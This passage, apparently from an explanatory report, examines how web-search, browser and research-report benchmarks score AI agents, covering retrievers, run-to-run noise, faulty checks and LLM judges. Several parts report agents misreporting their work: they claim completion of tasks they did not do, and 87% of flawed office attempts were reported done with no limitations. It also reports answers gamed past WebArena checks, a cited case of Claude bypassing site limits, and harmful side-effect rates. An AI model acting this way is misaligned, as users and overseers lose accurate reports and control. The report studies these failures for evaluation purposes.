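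To add distracting documents to the corpus, the team also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then downloaded up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. For a question about a co-authored paper on bread-making, one simpler question was which research publications mention cultural traditions. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. The average question has about six supporting documents, three of which contain the answer, and 76 distractors.

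The team gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for them with the better of two search engines. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right documents among the distractors, which is good evidence that the benchmark measures search.

### Swapping the search engine

The team compared two main kinds of search engine, or retriever. BM25, a method from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, so it can match a page that expresses the same idea in different words. The table shows each model's accuracy without search, with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding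 retriever from Alibaba.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3 embedding | Searches per question, BM25 / Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 / 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
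| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

The better retriever raised every model's accuracy, and most models needed fewer searches. GPT-5 gained 14 points because it found 79% of the supporting documents, up from 62% with BM25. It had already made up for much of BM25's weakness by continuing to search. If the full question is the only query, BM25's top five results contain just 1.2% of the supporting documents.

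How much the search engine adds to a score depends on the model. Replacing BM25 with the Qwen3 retriever raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7 points and Sonnet 4's by 22. The retriever can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but lost to it by 8.1 points with the Qwen3 retriever. With 830 questions, both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Testing every agent with the same search engine is therefore fairer than letting the engines differ, but the resulting ranking may hold only for that engine.

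How the agent reads its results also affects its score. In these tests, the search tool returned five results and showed only the first 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or part of one). For 13.5% of the questions, every document that contained the answer had it after that cutoff. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question. In a separate test, they had a small language model reorder the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw them, and accuracy rose to 47.1%. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the same corpus without a retriever, using ordinary terminal commands.

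### Spending more on each question

Models that search more usually answer more questions correctly, with diminishing returns. With the Qwen3 retriever, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% at low reasoning effort with about 2 searches per question, 37.6% at medium effort with about 10, and 42.9% at high effort with about 18.

The same pattern appears on BrowseComp itself. Steel.dev lists four versions of a research agent from Parallel, a company that sells search tools. The versions' names suggest that each has twice the budget of the one before. They scored 45%, 51%, 56% and 58%. Parallel used only 100 questions, so the difference between each version and the next could be due to chance.

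Another way to use a larger budget is to run the agent several times and choose one of its answers. Zhao and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. A single attempt scored 49.5%, as did taking the most common of four answers, and voting barely improved with up to 16 attempts. On hard questions, a correct answer may appear only once among several plausible wrong ones, so voting discards it.

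Choosing the answer the model was most confident in scored 59.5%. Choosing with the answer-checking system from Zhao and colleagues' audit scored 60.5% with four attempts and 70.0% with 16. With 12 attempts, the small model overtook a single run of the full GPT-5. A product could use any of these methods because they don't need the answer key, which pass@4 relies on to pick out a correct attempt.

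### Managing context and adding agents

Every page an agent reads takes up space in its context. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold has to end the search, summarise the history (often called compaction) or delete some of it.

The way an agent manages its context can affect its score as much as a new model can. According to Steel.dev, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% on BrowseComp with a simple method that folds up earlier context, and 78.6% with one that discards the history. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 52.0% to 67.5% with context management. Qwen3.5's higher score puts it 14th on Steel.dev's list of May 2026, and its lower one would tie for 24th. The developers reported these scores themselves, and other settings may have differed between the runs.

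Using a team of agents adds less, at least for strong models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9% and 78.4%. But a few points can change a ranking. Steel.dev ranks Kimi K2.6 above Opus 4.8 because it compares Kimi's team score of 86.3% with Opus's single-agent score of 84.3%. If it had used team scores for both, Opus 4.8 would lead.

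### One model in two scaffolds

The same model's score can vary widely with the setup. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on BrowseComp at the highest reasoning setting, but it scored between 40% and 53% when Parallel ran it in a shared scaffold with several search services. Both results are for the standard GPT-5.4, not the Pro version, which scored 89.3%.

Steel.dev doesn't report the reasoning effort for Parallel's runs, so the settings may differ even though the model's name is the same. Parallel capped the agent at 25 searches and page visits per question. GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a much smaller corpus and didn't require separate page visits, so the cap probably cut many attempts short. The gap of 30 to 43 points therefore combines the effects of the scaffold, the search service, the budget and perhaps the reasoning effort.

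Within Parallel's scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 51% and 53% with two versions of Parallel's search service, 42% with Tavily's and 40% with Exa's. These differences are better evidence about search services, because the rest of the setup was the same. But Parallel sells one of the products it compared, and if it used 100 questions, as in its other BrowseComp tests, even the largest gap, 13 points, is only borderline significant.

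A shared scaffold may also understate the ability of a model trained with different tools. But developers can tune their own scaffolds until BrowseComp scores stop rising. A buyer who will use the developer's product needs the developer's score, while someone building an agent around the model learns more from a test in a scaffold similar to their own.

### How much does a score change when nothing changes?

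Agents give different answers on different runs, so part of any gap between two scores is luck. Suppose an agent has probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly on one run. If luck on one question is independent of luck on the others, the standard deviation of its score over repeated runs is

√(v / n)

where n is the number of questions and v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Questions that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to v. Conveniently, v equals pass@2 minus pass@1, because the chance of at least one success in two tries is pᵢ + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

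Zhao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of v. GPT-5-mini answered 49.5% of the questions correctly in one try, and their figures imply that it answered 61% correctly at least once in four tries. Since pass@2 can't exceed pass@4, v is at most 11.5%. It is at least a third of that, because each extra try adds no more than the one before. The table gives the resulting noise for agents about as erratic as GPT-5-mini.

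| Questions in the test | Standard deviation of one run | Smallest gap between two single runs that luck rarely explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,266 | 0.6 to 1.0 points | 1.5 to 2.6 points |
| 200 | 1.4 to 2.4 points | 3.8 to 6.6 points |
| 100 | 2.0 to 3.4 points | 5.4 to 9.4 points |

The leading agents' results may vary less between runs, because they get most questions right. For agents that score about 91%, v can't exceed 8.2%, so a gap of more than 2.2 points on the full BrowseComp is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Smaller gaps could be real if the agents are very consistent, but GPT-6 Astra's 0.3-point lead over Kimi K3 would be significant only if v were below about 0.15%, meaning that the agents got almost exactly the same questions right in every run.

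Direct measurements for web agents are scarce. *AgentSWE* (2026) measured the same simple agent four times on BrowseComp and found a standard deviation of 10.4 points. If chance affected each question independently, it could produce that much variation only in a test of about 23 questions or fewer. In a larger test, the variation would have to come from something that affects many questions at once, such as an hour-long search outage. Four measurements also only roughly estimate the true spread.

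Researchers have studied variation between runs more closely in coding agents than in web agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six setups ten times each on 500 programming tasks. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Detecting half the improvement takes four times as many runs because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points even with the randomness in a model's choice of words turned off, because the computing infrastructure also introduces variation. For web agents, search results that change from day to day add further noise.

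### Does a fixed corpus still measure web search?

A fixed corpus reduces some of this noise but also leaves out part of the task. BrowseComp-Plus dropped 42 questions that depend on distances from Google Maps, and others whose supporting pages could not be downloaded. Its corpus contains only text, so agents don't have to deal with interactive pages or video. Up to 5% of the documents support the answer to some question, a far higher share than on the web.

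These changes seem to make searching easier. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, 10 points less than with the Qwen3 retriever on the fixed corpus. The two setups differ in both documents and ranking method, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size by adding millions of educational web pages, which brought the total to 9.8 million documents. As they conclude, the ranking of retrievers stayed the same, but the gap narrowed. Qwen3-32B's gain from using the embedding retriever fell from 6.9 points to 1.7, which is small enough to be chance. They tested only two weak agents, which each searched fewer than two times per question, so the effect on persistent agents such as GPT-5 is unknown.

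A newer approach pairs existing questions with a document collection that wasn't built around them. *CMASS* (2026) uses ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents assembled to train language models. It keeps a question only if the collection supports every step needed to reach the answer, because a passage can contain the answer without showing that it fits the question's clues. *CORE* (2026), a study of context management, already tests agents on both BrowseComp-Plus and its ClimbMix version. The larger collection makes the search problem more realistic, but it probably favours questions about well-documented subjects.

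Developers are also moving away from the live web. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, and *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its top models on a cached web.

The best recent evidence that simulated search resembles real search comes from training. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a small research agent for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released it in December 2026. Their software has an agent write research questions about a collection of documents. It then predicts what an agent would search for, downloads the matching pages once, and serves them from a local search engine during training.

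Agents tested on the live web averaged 27.5% accuracy before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training in simulation. In earlier work, agents trained on local collections did worse on the real web, but the agents trained in simulation showed no such loss. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* puts the search fees at $17.52 for simulation and $4,548 for the live web.

This result shows that an agent can learn skills in simulated search that work on the live web, so simulated and live search must have a lot in common. It doesn't show that scores in simulation predict scores on the live web, because the experiment measured how much one model improved, and a test has to rank different agents correctly. A simulation could train every agent well and still favour those that suit its search engine, as BM25 favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro over Sonnet 4.

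Another of their findings suggests that a good training environment can be a poor test. Agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. The weaker retriever's poor results may make it useful for training, but they also make it a poor replica of Google. To validate a fixed corpus as a test, researchers would need to run many agents on the same questions in the corpus and on the live web, then compare the rankings.

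### What a score report should disclose

Reports vary in how much of the setup they describe. Steel.dev's entry for Opus 4.8 gives its tools, reasoning effort, context method and number of agents, whereas its entry for Opus 4.7 gives little beyond the score. For two scores to be comparable, the reports need to state:

- the exact model version and reasoning setting
- the search service or retriever, the dates of the runs, and how many results the agent saw and how much of each
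- the other tools, such as a page reader or code execution, and any blocked sites
- how the scaffold handled a full context
- the number of agents, the number of attempts per question and the rule for choosing the final answer
- the limits on searches, tokens and time, along with the average amounts used and the cost
- which questions the evaluators used, and any corrections to the answer key
- the grading model and its instructions
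- the number of complete runs and the spread of their scores, preferably with results for each question.

The grader also affects the score, even when answers are short. With the Qwen3 retriever, GPT-5 scored 70.1% when GPT-4.1 graded its answers and 71.7% when Qwen3-32B did. Checking whether the response contained the reference answer gave 65.2%.

Cost can also change which agent looks preferable. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests with the Qwen3 retriever, Claude Opus 4 cost $1,842 to run and answered 36.1% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 cost $90 and answered 35.4%.

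## Do tests of acting on websites measure skill at using the web?

Some website-action benchmarks test agents on controlled copies of websites and use programs to check what the agents did. Others send agents to live websites and have a person or an LLM judge whether they succeeded.

### Copied sites and live sites

WebArena, the best-known test on copied sites, has 812 tasks on an online shop, the shop's back office, a discussion forum, a site for managing software projects and a map. Programs score each task by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer, checking which page the agent reached, or inspecting the site afterwards. Evaluators can reset the copies before each run, so every agent starts from the same state and can place orders or delete posts without harming anyone. Steel.dev's *WebArena* page listed a top score of 71.6% in March 2026, compared with about 78% for people.

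A handful of copied sites can't represent the variety of the web, and even copies need upkeep. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks because its team could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require.

WebVoyager uses 15 live websites. A language model generated its tasks from examples in Mind2Web, an older dataset, and another model judges success from screenshots and the agent's final message. On live sites, agents have to deal with redesigns and pop-ups, but a task can stop working at any time. Steel.dev warns that WebVoyager scores are unusually sensitive to changes in the sites, to which tasks a developer has removed, and to the choice of judge. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) also found that some WebVoyager tasks are ambiguous.

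### Why high WebVoyager scores did not carry over

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of about 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on a broader benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people graded each run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and an agent based on Claude 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%. The oldest of these four, SeeAct from early 2024, did as well as the other three.

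One reason for the drop is that many WebVoyager tasks require little use of a website. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer on that page. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. It solved about 3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks that took a person at least 11 steps. A WebVoyager score could therefore partly reflect skill with a search engine. The experiment doesn't show how often the leading agents took this shortcut. Xue and colleagues also changed the rules for the comparison by starting the six agents on the right website and telling them not to use Google.

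WebVoyager's grading was also too lenient. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, its judging method agreed with people 74% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and 79% with OpenAI's o4-mini. The WebVoyager paper had reported 85.3% agreement. Agents sometimes described work they hadn't done, and the judge accepted the description.

The replacement, WebJudge, does not use the agent's final message. A language model lists the task's requirements, keeps the screenshots it rates as relevant, and decides whether the run met the requirements. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it gave differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

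The small average gap hides errors that cancel out. WebJudge's estimate of Operator's success rate was only 3 points too low, but its verdict differed from the human one on about 49 of the 300 tasks. These figures imply that WebJudge marked about 29 successful runs as failures and about 20 unsuccessful runs as successes. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebJudge gave Operator 71.8%, over 10 points too high. An automatic judge of this quality can give a rough success rate, but a developer shouldn't rely on its verdict on any single run.

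These results are a poor guide to current agents. In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues listed a top score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, for GPT-5 in SeeAct's scaffold. Operator had scored higher that spring with an older model, and the scaffold probably explains much of the difference. In their tests with a general-purpose scaffold, Claude 3.7 scored at most 39.3%, 17 points below its result with Anthropic's own computer-use tools. Changes to the grading and the sites may also have contributed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported only a gain in speed on Mind2Web, with GPT-6 Astra and updated software finishing tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Current agents can almost certainly do better than 42.3%, since leading models are close to the ceiling on several similar tests.

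### When the checks are wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025; a different team from GISA's) gives a checklist based on two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that passing the check shows that the agent completed the task. The paper reports problems with outcome validity in WebArena.

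Some of WebArena's checks only look for the right words in the agent's answer, so an agent can pass by listing several possible answers. On tasks with no valid answer, the LLM judge accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's corrected release of the benchmark, notes that when a task asked for information from a page, an agent could pass the original check by opening the right page without reporting anything.

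WebArena's checks also reject some correct work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 tasks selected from WebArena and had people review every failure. In each configuration, the reviewers found 9 to 14 successes that the checks had marked as failures, and correcting these raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. Many were correct answers in an unexpected format. In others, the agent had changed the site correctly but the final check missed the change.

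Such errors can lead to wrong conclusions about what helps an agent. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 actions to 25 in one configuration, the original score fell from 29.7% to 26.1%, as if the extra actions did harm. After human review, the scores were 35.2% and 34.5%, a difference of one task.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 23 WebArena runs scored as failures and found that five (22%) were really successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 42%. The rate was 8% to 11% in Gan and colleagues' larger sample. Both teams looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise scores.

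Xue and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier set of human-graded runs, part of a project called AgentRewardBench. The graders judged about a fifth of the WebArena runs that passed the programmed checks to be failures. Many more runs failed the checks even though the graders judged them successful, and most of these came from two of the four models.

| Model | WebArena success, human graders | WebArena success, programmed checks | Gap in points |
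|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 4.0 |

Claude scored 1.3 points higher than Qwen under the programmed checks and almost 22 points higher under human grading. A stronger agent has more successes for a faulty check to reject, but this explains only part of the difference. The checks counted 44% fewer successes than the human graders did for Claude, but only 11% fewer for Qwen. The percentages imply fewer than 80 runs per model, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but adding the same correction to every WebArena score wouldn't fix the comparison.

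The corrected release requires agents to reply in a fixed format that states the type of task they performed, whether it succeeded and what data they found. Software then converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form, so "Jan" matches "January". The software also checks a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site, so evaluators can regrade old runs without running the site again. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on this release, reports about 11% fewer wrongly rejected successes for the one agent it tested.

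Two scores with the same label, "WebArena" or "WebArena-Verified Hard", may come from different tests because there are several corrected versions. *Surfer 2* (2025) made its own corrections to 71 WebArena tasks, in one case changing the expected number of orders from 24 to 21. The Hard subset of WebArena-Verified, the official correction, has 137 tasks in its paper but 258 in ServiceNow's documentation.

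Tasks on live sites can break, which adds irrelevant difficulty to a test. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, released in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. In the sample that Dong and colleagues examined, five of the 23 failed AssistantBench runs failed because of problems such as a search engine error or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, and had lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.

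### An office test that top models almost ace

The best agents now make few mistakes on routine work when the tasks function properly and the checks are reliable. In December 2026, *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reported results on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and files in a real OneDrive folder. It sees only screenshots, not the document's underlying text, and can act only through the browser, mostly by clicking and typing. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

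GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Because tasks can earn partial credit, these scores are average marks, not the share of tasks done perfectly. Two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line account for all of Opus's lost points, over 90% of Astra's and over 80% of Terra's and Sol's. On the other 50 tasks, the four models scored between 99.5% and 100%. Opus's 98% average implies that it earned only about half the marks on the two line tasks.

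The order of the top four therefore depends on which model is best at tracing a line. Tracing a line is a visual skill that matters for some web pages but has little to do with operating a browser. In an audit of seven models, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Five models, including Terra, Opus and Sol, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving.

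Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, letting models edit the same files by writing code. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, at a third to a half of the cost. An average attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. Because the task and the grader stay the same, this comparison separates skill with the browser from knowledge of office work. It suggests that using the browser now lowers the best models' accuracy only slightly.

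The company tried to make the test harder by revising tasks until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and building on the parts of tasks where agents had gone wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. Keeping tasks that a model failed probably also kept faulty ones, as with BrowseComp. Most errors came from misreading, so building on them would have produced a harder test of vision.

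Agents also rarely reported their mistakes. They were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. A user who relied on these reports would have missed most of the flawed files. Comparing repeated attempts at a task would also miss many errors, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

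Leading models may also be near saturation on older public browser benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis goes too far in saying this of other public browser benchmarks in general. The best reported score on *WebArena-Pro*, which has 300 tasks on 20 copied applications and includes audio and video, is 37.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, scored this with a limit of 50 steps, so the current leaders would probably do better.

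### How long does a harder test last?

The first version of OSWorld is nearly saturated, and its designers have replaced it with a much harder one. Tasks in the first version typically take a person about two minutes, and the best agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2% by August. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), published in June, contains 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Many of them combine desktop programs with copies of websites for things like email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a tutorial, matching receipts to bank records, noticing an email that arrives partway through and asking the user about an inconsistency.

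Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains that evaluators can report either the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes or a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed per task. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's September figure for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, is a partial score, so comparing it with 20.6% would greatly exaggerate the progress. Even the 18-point rise from 54.8% is approximate, because OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access.

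The table also includes two results from Steel.dev. The last column gives the average partial score on tasks that were not completed, assuming that a completed task earns full marks.

| Agent | Reported | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Sai | August 2026 | 28.25% | 73.0% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline subset) | September 2026 | – | 72.6% | – |
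| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and grading) | By September 2026 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

Simular's agent Sai and Fable 5.1 earned the same average partial score on the tasks they failed to finish, so Fable's higher overall partial score comes entirely from finishing more tasks. Fable leads by 5 points on partial score and 13 points on completion rate.

Partial scores are easy to confuse with success rates. Sai completed just over a quarter of the tasks, but *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) presented its partial score as a success rate and concluded that the agent could handle about three-quarters of them without human help.

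The best completion rate doubled in about three months. At that pace, agents would approach 100% roughly eight months later, although Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading for Fable may explain part of the gain. A harder test with tasks nearly 50 times as long may therefore stay useful for only about a year. It will last longer if developers report completed tasks, because partial scores are already clustered between 70% and 78%.

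### Is browser use solved?

The office test is good evidence for the claim in its title, but that claim covers only office work. The agents followed clear instructions to edit files in three widely used programs, and could correct a mistake before finishing. Using the web also involves logins, pages that change and actions that are hard to undo. Benchmark designers tend to remove these features because they make scores hard to reproduce.

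WebArena logs the agent in before the task starts. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection. XLANG Lab built its own email and banking sites to avoid the blocks and layout changes of real ones. Each decision makes the score more reliable, but together they leave out much of what an agent would face on a customer's own accounts, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation.

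Tests under unstable conditions suggest that agents still have weaknesses. *WAREX* (Kara et al.) simulated common website failures during runs of WebArena, WebVoyager and a third benchmark, and success rates fell significantly. In the same paper, training a small model on examples of recovery raised its recovery rate by a relative 89%, so this weakness may be fairly easy to fix. The agents tested in *OSWorld 2.0* often missed information that arrived during a task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

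Serious mistakes also need a different kind of score, because partial credit can hide them. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints but pays the wrong person would earn a partial score of 96%. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking parts of the site that the agent had no reason to change, which would catch an agent that corrects a delivery address but cancels another order.

OpenAI tests for harmful side effects separately, using computer tasks it selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. These rates come from a developer's internal test and are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The same three models were much closer on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, with partial scores of 72.6%, 70.2% and 65.7%. Agents with similar capability scores can therefore differ several-fold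 in how often they do damage, which a buyer could not tell from those scores alone.

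## How are long research reports graded, and can the grades be trusted?

A program can check whether an agent changed the right delivery address, but not whether its 5,000-word report on government investment is good. Two excellent reports on that topic might cover different countries, draw on different sources and disagree about what matters most. A grader also has to check for problems that don't arise in a short answer, such as sections that contradict each other.

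Report benchmarks therefore need a substitute for the answer key. Some compare the report with another report, some check it against the pages it cites, and others grade it against a list of criteria. An LLM judge usually grades the reports, because paying experts to read thousands of long reports would cost too much.

### RACE: comparison with a reference report

When Du and colleagues had a judge score reports one at a time, it tended to give them all high marks. They therefore built RACE, the main grading method of DeepResearch Bench, around a comparison with a reference report on the same task. RACE has four steps:

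1. The judge reads the task and sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights.
2. For each of these dimensions, the judge writes criteria specific to the task and gives each a weight.
3. The judge reads the report alongside the reference and marks both on every criterion.
4. RACE combines the marks into one weighted mark for the report (m) and one for the reference (r).

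The final score is

100 × m / (m + r)

If the report and the reference both earn 8, the score is 100 × 8/16 = 50. If the report earns 9 instead, the score is 52.9. The table shows other cases, assuming marks out of ten.

| Report's mark | Score if the reference earns 8 | Score if the reference earns 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| 9 | 52.9 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 62.5 |

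The formula shrinks differences between reports, especially good ones. If the reference report has a mark of 8, raising another report's mark from 4 to 5 adds 5.1 points to its score, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 2.9. In the original results from spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 48.9 and OpenAI's agent 47.0. If the references had marks of about 8, those scores correspond to marks of roughly 7.6 and 7.1, so Google's lead was larger than it looks.

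RACE also favours consistent agents. If the reference reports are given marks of 8, an agent with marks of 9 and 5 on two tasks gets an average RACE score of 45.7, while an agent with two marks of 7 gets 46.7. Both agents have a mean mark of 7, but their scores differ by about half of Gemini's lead over OpenAI.

A report's score also depends on the reference report it is compared with. A report that the judge rates 8 can score 50 or 57, depending on how the judge rates the reference. Du and colleagues took their references from the April 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so a score above 50 for a newer agent shows only that the judge rates its reports higher than that version's. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and the top-ranked agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research itself. Its score of nearly 50 is about what we would expect when an agent is compared with its own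 earlier reports.

### How closely does RACE match expert opinion?

Du and colleagues compared RACE with human graders on 50 Chinese tasks. Four agents wrote a report for each task, and three experts graded each report. Given two reports on the same task, RACE and an expert ranked the same one higher 71.3% of the time, and two experts did so 68.4% of the time. When the judge scored reports without RACE's criteria or reference, its ranking matched an expert's only 58.9% of the time.

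RACE's higher figure doesn't mean that it grades better than an expert. Suppose most experts prefer the same report in each pair, and each expert independently picks that report with the same probability. That probability has to be about 80% for two experts to agree 68.4% of the time. A judge that always picked the report most experts prefer would therefore agree with individual experts about 80% of the time. RACE's 71.3% implies that it picks that report in about 85% of pairs. This simple model ignores ties, but it shows how an automatic grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other and still make many mistakes.

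The low agreement between experts is also a problem for the benchmark. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the experts' 68.4% agreement is only 37% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores were so inconsistent that Du and colleagues left those tasks out of part of their analysis. Caban recommends a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.67 even for exploratory evaluations, and argues for defining the quality being judged more precisely when experts fall short of that. Experts may disagree partly because they have different but reasonable priorities, which no single score can fully represent.

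Most of RACE's components make little difference to its agreement with experts. Removing all of its weights lowers agreement by only 0.2 points, to 71.1%, but removing the reference lowers it to 66.6%. That drop is the best argument for using a reference, even though doing so distorts the scale.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE's average scores for the agents and the experts' averages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only four agents, one or two large gaps between their scores can produce a high correlation, and the plain scoring prompt reached 0.989. RACE can also reward polished writing. When *DREAM* (2026) planted reasoning flaws in fluent reports, the reports' RACE scores fell by only about 9% on average.

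### FACT: checking the citations

RACE removes citations before grading because long ones can distract the judge. A second method, FACT, checks the citations. A language model extracts each statement that has a cited web address and removes repeats of the same fact from the same page. Software downloads the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT then reports citation accuracy (the share of these statements that their pages support) and effective citations (the average number of supported statements per task).

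Citation accuracy and the number of effective citations can rank agents differently. Perplexity's research agent had an accuracy of 90.2% and 31 effective citations, while Gemini's had 81.4% and 111. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool reached 94.0% but averaged fewer than ten effective citations. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing only its safest statements, or raise its number of effective citations by adding more citations. Reporting both figures makes either tactic easier to notice.

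FACT also doesn't check statements without a citation, and it doesn't catch a false statement that the cited page supports. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks separately whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether its content supports the claim. Across 14 models, most links worked and led to relevant pages, but the models scored lowest on the third measure, factual accuracy. Factual accuracy also fell as the models searched more, while the other two measures held steady.

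*DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead checks whether statements are true, and classes each as right, wrong or unknown. About 77% of the statements it checked in Gemini's reports were right, compared with 59% in Perplexity's. Perplexity scored higher than Gemini on citation accuracy, although the two tests used different tasks and probably different versions of the agents. Every agent it tested had more unknown statements than wrong ones. Perplexity, for example, averaged about 16 unknown and 9 wrong statements per report. A citation check is therefore a poor substitute for a fact check, and a fact-checker can't settle many of the doubtful statements.

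### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 research prompts, which took more than 2,800 hours of work. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final check. People wrote all of the criteria because Sharma and colleagues worried that reviewers who start from a language model's draft would stay too close to it.

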